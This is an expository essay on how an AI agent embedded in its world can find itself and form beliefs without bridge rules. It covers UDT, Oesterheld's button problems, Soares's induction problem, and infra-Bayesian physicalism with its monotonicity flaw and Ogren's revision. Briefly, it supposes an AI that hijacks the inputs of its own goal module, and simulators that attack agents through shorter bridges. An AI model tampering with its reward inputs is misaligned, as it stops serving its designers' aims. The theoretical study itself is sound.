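$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{w} P(w)\,U(w_{\pi})$$

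where U measures how good a history is. It applies π* to whatever input it receives. In the course of a proof, the agent may notice that certain events in the world depend on one another exactly as its own inputs and outputs do. It finds its transistors this way, so to speak, and may find several copies of itself and coordinate them. No one has matched a percept to a physical state in advance.

Choosing a policy by its expected score across possible world programs can replace learning about a sensor, as a made-up example shows. A machine gains 1 point for pulling a lever when a lamp is red and loses 1 for pulling it when the lamp is green, and the colours are equally likely. In one world program, with prior probability 0.8, red gives the machine an input of 1 and green gives it a 0. In the other, with prior probability 0.2, the inputs are reversed. The best policy is to pull on a 1, which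 has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If a lamp known to be red always flashes first, a better policy is to pull when the second input matches the first, which has an expected score of 0.5 in both worlds. The machine never revises its priors, but it acts as it would if the first flash had taught it how its sensor works.

Here the wiring is part of each world's physics, so Cai's special clause about northern grays would become a faulty sensor somewhere on the grid. Destruction needs no special treatment either, because an anvil flattening the computer is just another event in a world program. The agent avoids it if U ranks the resulting history low.

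Yudkowsky had objected that UDT looked Cartesian, with reality "pre-sliced" into an environment and a program with hard boundaries. Slepnev gave his explanation in reply, and Wei Dai endorsed it. Another participant pointed out that even a structure that evolved by natural selection inside a cellular automaton would count, provided it was logically equivalent to the agent's source code. So the objection fails, at least for the part of the formula that represents the world.

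### What UDT leaves to be solved

Slepnev raised the first difficulty himself. U is a function of world histories, so the designers have to state the agent's goals in terms of basic physics. We know how we perceive paperclips, but nobody knows how to describe one at that level.

One suggestion was to include a module that counts paperclips, define U by its output, and set huge penalties for tampering with it. Slepnev replied that U must be a closed mathematical expression, with no loose term that refers to "perception." The designers would therefore need a mathematical model of how agents get their percepts. The model would have to settle, for instance, what an agent should expect when someone will copy its perception module only if the agent wins a lottery. Even with the right model, he wouldn't build such an AI, because it might hijack the module's inputs instead of doing useful work. He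 and others had tried and failed to define a version of UDT with goals about percepts, called "UDT-AIXI."

Another commenter proposed a function F that takes a model of physics and a word and returns whatever the word refers to in that model. Given "me," F would return some arrangement of billiard balls in a Newtonian model and a region of the wavefunction in a quantum one. Slepnev answered that the big problem is defining F. F is a bridge rule, since it links an agent's concepts to physical states. A UDT agent can therefore learn without a bridge rule but still needs one for its goals.

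The same commenter asked whether the agent needs its exact source code, since people recognize themselves without it. Slepnev agreed that doing without it would be good, but said nobody knew how to do that mathematically.

Wei Dai and Yudkowsky debated whether agents need special bridge hypotheses in 2014, under a later post in Bensinger's series. Wei Dai thought that the problem Bensinger was describing might already be solved. Wei Dai argued that the output of a decision algorithm is a logical fact with physical consequences, just as Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no physical computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. Uncertainty about whether a system really embodies a given algorithm is then the same kind as uncertainty about whether a machine is really searching for counterexamples. Any general intelligence must handle this uncertainty to apply mathematics to the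 world, so on this view agents and their experiences need no bridge hypotheses of their own.

Yudkowsky granted that UDT might answer one aspect of the problem. He listed what it leaves open:

- which prior to put on universes
- how to find the processes in a universe that are computationally equivalent to oneself
- how to reason about large objects without simulating their atoms
- how an agent composed of parts should modify itself
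- how to update when nothing fixes in advance which events count as sensory

He also noted that UDT, as he wrote it, still chooses among maps from sensory sequences to actions.

Wei Dai didn't see the difficulty with the last item, because he thought a preprocessor could turn the sensory data into a digital format and pass it to UDT. Yudkowsky asked what happens when someone adds a new sensor. He thought an AI with bridge hypotheses could choose to treat any event in its memory as an observation, while a UDT agent might have to build a successor with the new sensor. The UDT agent would then face the unsolved problem of how an agent that relies on proofs can trust a successor that reasons by the same rules.

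Wei Dai and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as a solution. Wei Dai called a problem solved once it was reduced to another that we must solve anyway, but Yudkowsky did not use the word that way. Wei Dai's argument makes it doubtful that percepts need their own category of hypothesis, but it reduces the problem of percepts to the general problem of recognizing a computation in a physical system, which remained unsolved.

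UDT's proofs have their own weakness, which decision theorists call the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent must choose between $5 and $10 and will take the $5. In ordinary logic, a false premise implies anything, so "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true. An agent that proved this sentence could take the $5 because of it. A UDT agent therefore needs a way to interpret "if my program did this" that avoids the problem.

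### When the choice depends on the bridge

Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory, argued in September 2017 that more familiar decision theories can't do without bridge hypotheses. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, treating the action as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. Both need the probability of each possible world given what the agent has observed.

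Suppose there are five possible worlds with equal priors. Two contain no agents, and a third contains agents but none that makes a particular observation. The fourth and fifth each contain one agent that makes it, so each has a probability of one half given the observation. If the agent in the fourth world presses a button and the one in the fifth does not, pressing is conclusive evidence for the fourth world. An evidential agent will therefore press if it prefers the fourth world to be real. The calculation assumes that we can tell which worlds contain the agent and what it observes there. This is easy for a world that contains only rocks, but Oesterheld thought it hard to specify in general.

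In his problem One Button Per World, only one of two possible worlds is real, and each contains an agent in a room with a button. The agents are similar and want the same things. The button in world 1 creates 1 unit of value, and the button in world 2 destroys 50. You know that the agent in world 1 is you, in the sense that it runs your algorithm. If the agent in world 2 may also be you, and the two worlds are equally likely, pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5. If that agent is not you, your existence rules out world 2, and pressing is worth +1. Under both decision theories, the advice changes between these two cases.

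In the second problem, One Button Per Agent, both agents exist in the same world, in separate rooms, and the payoffs are the same. The table gives the value of pressing compared with not pressing, using equal odds of being each agent whenever you could be either. For evidential theory, the values in the second problem are for agents that always act alike.

| Problem | Could agent 2 be you? | Causal theory | Evidential theory |
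|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per World | Yes | −24.5 | −24.5 |
| One Button Per World | No | +1 | +1 |
| One Button Per Agent | Yes | −24.5 | −49 |
| One Button Per Agent | No | +1 | −49 |

The two theories differ in the last row. A causal agent that is sure it is agent 1 presses, because pressing has no effect on the other room. An evidential agent doesn't press, because pressing is evidence that agent 2 presses too. Even a weak correlation is enough for this, as long as pressing raises the probability that agent 2 presses by more than 2 percentage points.

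Oesterheld compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that you will leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, since your choice can't change what is in the boxes. But if the predictor simulates you, and you might be the simulation, your choice may cause the million to be there. Whether a causal agent takes one box or two can then depend on whether it counts the predictor's model of it as itself.

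The numbers are deliberately extreme, because with a loss of half a unit in world 2, the agent should press under either bridge. Still, the examples show that two agents with the same goals, prior over worlds and decision theory can act in opposite ways because they disagree about what counts as "me."

### Whether there is a fact to find

Oesterheld suspected that no statement of the form "this physical process implements this algorithm" is objectively true or false, because there seems to be no way to test such a statement. A rock passes through a long series of physical states, and with a contrived enough encoding we can read those states as the steps of almost any calculation.

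In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill raises the same doubt against a close relative of UDT, in which an agent chooses as though it set the output of every copy of its algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours seems to depend on what its users mean by the sign. One reply is that, when a sum is too hard to do in your head, you can learn what either calculator will show by looking at the other, whether or not we say they run the same algorithm. A decision-maker may need only this correlation between the displays.

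Oesterheld had considered a test of this kind, under which a process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. He set it aside because processes can reach the same results by different steps. Insertion sort puts a list in order by moving one item at a time into place, while merge sort orders each half and then combines them. Given 4 3 2 1, insertion sort passes through 2 3 4 1 and merge sort through 3 4 1 2, though both end at 1 2 3 4. If an algorithm's experience depends on its steps, the two have different experiences. This objection is serious for a theory of experience but weaker for a theory of choice, where only the algorithm's result changes the world.

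His alternative was to stop looking for the agent in the world and instead add to every world model an extra entity, causally cut off from everything else, that represents the agent. The agent then acts as though it were certainly this entity, which he calls a "logical zombie," a term from Benja Fallenstein. He doesn't claim that zombies exist, but adding one to every model means the agent never has to decide which worlds contain it. The agent evaluates each option by how the zombie's choice correlates with events, so worlds where nothing correlates with the choice don't affect the comparison. Causal decision theory can't use this method, because a zombie causes nothing and all its options would be equally good.

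Under this theory, the agent should not press the button in either One Button Per Agent or One Button Per World. The second result is odd. World 2 keeps its prior probability even if it very obviously contains no implementation of the agent. So as long as the press there still correlates with the zombie's choice, the agent gives up a guaranteed gain because of a world that its own existence rules out.

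One can defend this by arguing that the agent would have chosen never to press before it knew which world was real, since that policy beats always pressing by 24.5. Oesterheld accepts that kind of argument when an agent could have committed itself in advance. But no agent can commit itself before it exists, and he found it counterintuitive to ignore one's own existence as evidence. He wasn't sure what to make of the theory, and wondered whether it might be better to keep ordinary evidential theory and treat anything that could be you as yourself.

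Wei Dai replied that UDT had dealt with the problem this way from the start. He had meant it as a variant of evidential decision theory in which the "action" is the fact that a certain source code implements a certain policy. The zombie version looked more complex to him, and he couldn't see what additional problem it solved. Oesterheld agreed that his theory was probably equivalent to the most natural evidential version of theories like UDT, but said he had developed it to avoid bridge hypotheses. Others had left evidential decision theory because of its verdicts in puzzle cases, many of which he accepted. Two people reached nearly the same theory for different reasons, which is a modest point in its favor, but both versions still lack a method for working out which physical events depend on the choice.

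A month after his first argument, Oesterheld returned to correlation in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (2017), which proposes, roughly, that an agent identify with every object in the world that correlates perfectly with it. This can include agents that see something different but face a decision of the same structure. The two sorting programs then count as one, which suits the button problems, where all that matters is whether the other button goes down when yours does. Infra-Bayesian physicalism later introduced the bridge transform, a formal test for which programs a world runs. Correlation between choices helps less with Cai's original problem, because an agent that finds its double this way still has to work out which of the double's wires carries the signal for magenta.

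## Formal theories of an agent inside its world

UDT and Oesterheld's theory both lack a method for finding a program in a physical world. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to state exactly what a learner inside its world has to do, but he also lacked such a method.

### Soares's induction problem

From its sensory data, the agent must infer a universe that contains the agent and computes it. Soares builds this problem by analogy with Solomonoff's, which he states as a test with a set of environments, a score and a weighting. The environments are all Turing machines M that write bits on a tape. Before each bit, the agent A gives a probability that it will be 1, and its score S_M(A) adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the bits that came. The total score weights the machines by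 a simplicity prior, where ⟨M⟩ is the length of M in bits:

$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, S_M(A)$$

Soares wanted an equally exact score for an agent inside its world, but all three choices cause problems. Testing the agent against every Turing machine would be strange, because almost none of them contain it. The test could be limited to machines that "embed" the agent's algorithm, but nobody had managed to define embedding. The set of machines must also include the real universe, even if current physics is wrong about it.

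The agent's score is no easier to define. Soares asks whether an agent should get credit for building a new sensor, or for changing its surroundings so that they are easier to predict. We also can't weight possible realities by simplicity until we know what kind of object a possible reality is.

Like AIXI, a Solomonoff inductor is too large to appear among its own hypotheses, and Soares shows that shrinking it doesn't help. He considers a version limited to machines whose descriptions are shorter than some limit and which run for at most t steps per turn. The inductor has to run all these machines, so it takes more than t steps per turn, and so does any universe that computes it. It therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. It can still be useful, just as a weather forecast can be good without simulating every molecule of air, but it loses Solomonoff's guarantee.

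Soares also describes a game called Heating Up. An agent can take one prize from a box, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking it takes a very long calculation, and a thermometer destroys the prizes if the calculation makes the agent too hot. The reward therefore depends on both the action and how the agent computes it. AIXI's environments receive only actions, so none of them can represent this game.

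### Beliefs about programs and physics together

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, propose a definition of what it means for a world to run a program, and build a theory of naturalized induction on it. (In the debate about consciousness, a physicalist was an opponent of computationalism. A physicalist agent here is one that gives itself no special place in the universe, and the theory is thoroughly computationalist.)

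It extends their earlier theory, infra-Bayesianism. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy explains infra-Bayesianism as a way to analyze learners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. An infra-Bayesian belief is a set of probability distributions that aren't ranked by likelihood. The set represents Knightian uncertainty, which no single probability captures. For example, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias might allow every bias from 0 to 1, without saying how likely each one is. The agent picks the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the set.

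The designers fix a finite list of programs. A computational universe y assigns an output to every program on the list. An agent with limited time doesn't know which assignment is correct, just as most people don't know whether 13,872,901,381 is prime. A hypothesis Θ is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where x is a physical state. One hypothesis may describe physical states using atoms and another using fields.

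The bridge transform adds a third item, α, the set of computational universes compatible with everything physical. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If the answer is 63 in every member of α, the world runs that calculation. If the answer is 16 in one member and 42 in another, nothing physical depends on it, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

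The transform of Θ is the set of all distributions θ over triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions. First, y is always a member of α. Second, for every rule s that replaces computational universes with others,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma\times\Phi}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta \;\in\; \Theta$$

Here Γ is the set of computational universes and Φ the set of physical states. From right to left, the formula applies s to y while leaving α and x unchanged, discards any triple whose new y is outside α, and then drops α. The result must belong to Θ. (Discarding triples can leave probabilities that sum to less than 1, so Θ also includes every scaled-down version of its members.) In other words, however we change the outputs within α, the hypothesis must still allow the physical state.

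### One program and one lamp

Suppose the list contains one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and the physical world is a single lamp. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

Under the first hypothesis, the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. Suppose someone claims that the output is 1, the lamp is on and the program is not running, so α = {0, 1}. If s changes 1 to 0, we keep the triple because 0 is in α, which leaves an output of 0 and a lit lamp. The hypothesis forbids this combination, so the claim fails. If α = {1} instead, the changed output is outside α and we discard the triple, so nothing forbidden remains, and we conclude that the world must be running the program.

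Under the second hypothesis, the lamp is on whatever the program outputs. Now α = {0, 1} passes the test, but so does α = {1}. If the world's state would differ with the output, the definition therefore implies that the program runs, but if the state would stay the same, the program may or may not run. Kosoy and Appel want this asymmetry because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that do depend on the program.

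The transform gives the expected result in intermediate cases. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and 0.3 if it is 0. This is equivalent to the lamp ignoring the output with probability 0.4 (in which case it is on three times out of four) and copying it with probability 0.6. By a theorem in the paper, 0.4 is the highest probability that the transform allows for the program not running.

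Reversing the wiring, so that the lamp is on exactly when the output is 0, doesn't change whether the program counts as running. This matters for Bensinger's AI with the microscope, which had to work out whether positive voltage was a 1 or a 0. A physicalist agent can recognize that some transistors run a program under either code, but it has to keep the two codes as separate hypotheses. If we mix them half and half over the same two lamp states, a lit lamp no longer reveals the output, and the mixture allows for the program not running. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis before mixing the results.

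### Why one probability is not enough

In a comment on the post, Kosoy explains that ordinary probabilities make the transform degenerate, so that more or less every program is always running. In the lamp example, suppose the lamp still stays on whatever the output, but each output now has a probability of one half. If the program is not running, α = {0, 1} throughout, and s can be chosen to turn every output into 1. Output 1 then has a probability of 1, but the hypothesis gives it one half, so the test fails. The program therefore has to be running, even though nothing depends on it. Under Knightian uncertainty, the claim that the program is not running passed because the hypothesis put no limit on the probability of either output.

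A program whose output the agent already knows also counts as running. Kosoy remarks, for example, that the universe is always running 2 + 2. What runs therefore seems to depend on what the agent knows, which is awkward for a theory meant to give no observer a special place. Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent is itself physical, so once it has learned a fact, something physical does depend on that fact. They think this may make what runs objective after all, but they have not proved it.

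### How the agent finds itself

The list of programs includes the agent's own, with an entry for each history of percepts and actions it might have. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that can see only a red room or a green room. Program R computes what the agent does after seeing red, and program G computes what it does after seeing green. If its choice after red would make a physical difference and its choice after green would not, the world must run R and need not run G. This places the agent in the red room without anyone specifying which particles make up its camera. A hypothesis can also imply several copies of the agent, or none.

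Like a UDT agent, the agent chooses a whole policy. For each policy, it keeps the triples in which its program follows that policy, and it picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. But Kosoy and Appel require the program to follow the policy only on histories whose earlier steps the world actually ran. Plain UDT would extend the requirement to copies that someone had started with false memories, which would prevent the agent from learning because it couldn't trust its memory. Kosoy and Appel call this part of the definition tentative.

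When a sealed boundary does separate the agent from its environment, the theory assigns a policy the same loss as the older Cartesian framework does, provided that nobody simulates the agent in situations that never happen to it.

A partial answer to Soares's question about scoring is to draw policies at random from a baseline and measure how often they do at least as well as the agent. If only one in 1,024 does, the agent scores 10 bits. His question about weighting remains open, since the paper leaves a natural simplicity prior for these hypotheses to future work.

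### What became of the bridge hypothesis

Cai needed a belief about where it was and which tiles produced which colours. A physicalist agent derives both from its joint beliefs about programs and physics. It can do this because the theory assumes several things that Cai did not have:

- The agent knows its own source code.
- Someone has chosen the list of programs, and the fixed sets of possible percepts and actions.
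- The agent has a prior over hypotheses with different kinds of physical states.
- A fixed relation connects what the agent sees on its computer to what programs output. If it asks the computer to run a program and reads "1," the output is 1.

The last of these looks like a small bridge axiom, although it connects percepts to mathematics instead of physics. The fixed set of percepts also leaves unanswered Yudkowsky's question about what happens when someone adds a new sensor. Still, these assumptions concern the agent's own program and computer, which its designers know far better than they know the laws of nature.

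Kosoy and Appel say that their hypotheses need no bridge rules and so avoid the complexity these would add, which should let the agent learn faster. They argue that this complexity can be a much greater handicap for an agent that has to act than for a Solomonoff inductor, for which a bridge of a thousand bits adds only about a thousand bits of loss. If an agent gets a reward only for entering the right n-digit password, the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with n.

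The change also removes a bias towards the observer. "Every pixel of my camera is black" is a short description in terms of percepts, so a Cartesian agent can add "and after that, the laws of physics change" without making its hypothesis much longer. In terms of particles, a towel over a camera is a very complicated event, and a law of physics that mentioned it would be extremely long. For the same reason, simulators can no longer gain an overwhelming advantage by offering a shorter bridge, though Kosoy and Appel accept that such attacks remain possible.

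In February 2023, a mathematician who had spent three months studying the theory on a research fellowship questioned whether it makes the correct hypothesis simpler. Besides a short set of physical laws, the hypothesis has to include beliefs about what programs output and how those outputs relate to physics. Kosoy replied that every agent needs beliefs about calculations it hasn't done. That accounts for the beliefs about outputs, but not for the beliefs about how they relate to physics, which take the place of the bridge rule. Perhaps the agent could work out that relation by reasoning, as it would any mathematical fact. Nobody has proved that this is easier than learning a bridge rule, and Kosoy and Appel say they have not yet proved any faster rate of learning.

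### Values that cannot count a computation as bad

Unfortunately, the asymmetry in the lamp example means that the agent can't act on a preference against a program running. Suppose it assigns a loss of 1 if the world runs a certain program, such as a detailed simulation of someone being tortured, and 0 if not. The transform always allows that the program is running. Because the agent plans for the worst case, its expected loss is 1 whatever it does, so this preference never affects its decisions. If it instead prefers that the program run, it can act on that preference, because some hypotheses guarantee that the program runs and others don't.

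Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle, meaning that running more computations can never make things worse. In the two-room example, seeing neither room must be the worst outcome and seeing both must be the best. For a selfish agent, death is the worst thing that can happen, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse. An agent that cares about more than itself can't consider any additional, disconnected world worse than not having that world.

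People seem to think that some lives and some worlds are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offer several responses, and find it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also suggest that the damage might be limited in practice. An AI that adopted a monotonic version of its user's values would choose wrongly if it had to pick between destroying everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong.

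The 2023 critic still objected that, on this account, an agent offered an ice cream in exchange for creating a hell would take the ice cream. The best defence the critic had heard was that a finite universe has limited room, so a hell would take the place of something good. But the same agent would have no objection to putting everyone on Earth in labour camps if that brought forward its colonization of space. I think that example is enough to disqualify the original theory as an account of what people value.

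 The critic concluded that the framework had failed, and advised newcomers to try to build their own theory first.

The critic also complained that infra-Bayesianism had produced few results that AIXI couldn't match. In reply to a related comment, Kosoy said that an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward in repeated versions of Newcomb's problem where ordinary reinforcement learning fails, provided that nothing depends on what the agent would do after an observation that can never occur. This result belongs to the older theory and doesn't concern bridges. In a follow-up, *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, the critic argued that the older theory has the same flaw, given some reasonable extra assumptions.

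### Ogren's revision

Marcus Ogren's post of April 2025 removes the monotonicity principle, using mathematics that Ogren credits to Kosoy. It replaces the original transform with a "conservative" one. Of the distributions that pass the original test, the new transform starts from those in which α is as large as possible, so that the world runs no more than it has to. The rest of the construction turns these into a proper infra-Bayesian belief. For the lamp, the two versions compare as follows:

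| Hypothesis | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp shows the output | The program runs | The program runs |
| The lamp ignores the output, which is unknown | The program may or may not run | The program does not run |
| The lamp ignores the output, which is known to be 1 | The program runs | The program runs |

The summary is now correct for a program whose output is unknown. An agent can also act on a preference that a program not run, because some hypotheses now guarantee that the program isn't running.

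The last two rows show the drawback of the conservative transform. Learning that the output is 1 makes a hypothesis more precise, which should only rule possibilities out, as it does under the original transform. Under the conservative transform, the agent instead goes from being sure that the program isn't running to being sure that it is, although the lamp hasn't changed. Ogren gives an example of this kind in a footnote and notes that complete ignorance about how computation relates to physics becomes a confident claim that they are unconnected.

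Kosoy and Appel had considered a very similar change in 2021. They called it an easy way to escape monotonicity, but expected that losing this property would make the agent worse at learning. It is not yet known whether they were right, because the theory doesn't explain how physicalist agents learn. Ogren calls this its biggest remaining gap. The revision also calls some later work into question. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends the framework to quantum physics, but several of its proofs rely on the monotonicity principle.

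Kosoy has sketched a possible account of learning. Because some mistakes are permanent, as V_V pointed out, Kosoy doesn't require the agent to learn the physics of its world in every case. Instead, the agent has to learn what programs output, which is possible with enough computing power and would let it approximate the best plan under its prior over physical universes. Kosoy assumes that the agent can ignore the side effects of its own calculations, but in Soares's Heating Up game those side effects destroy the prizes.
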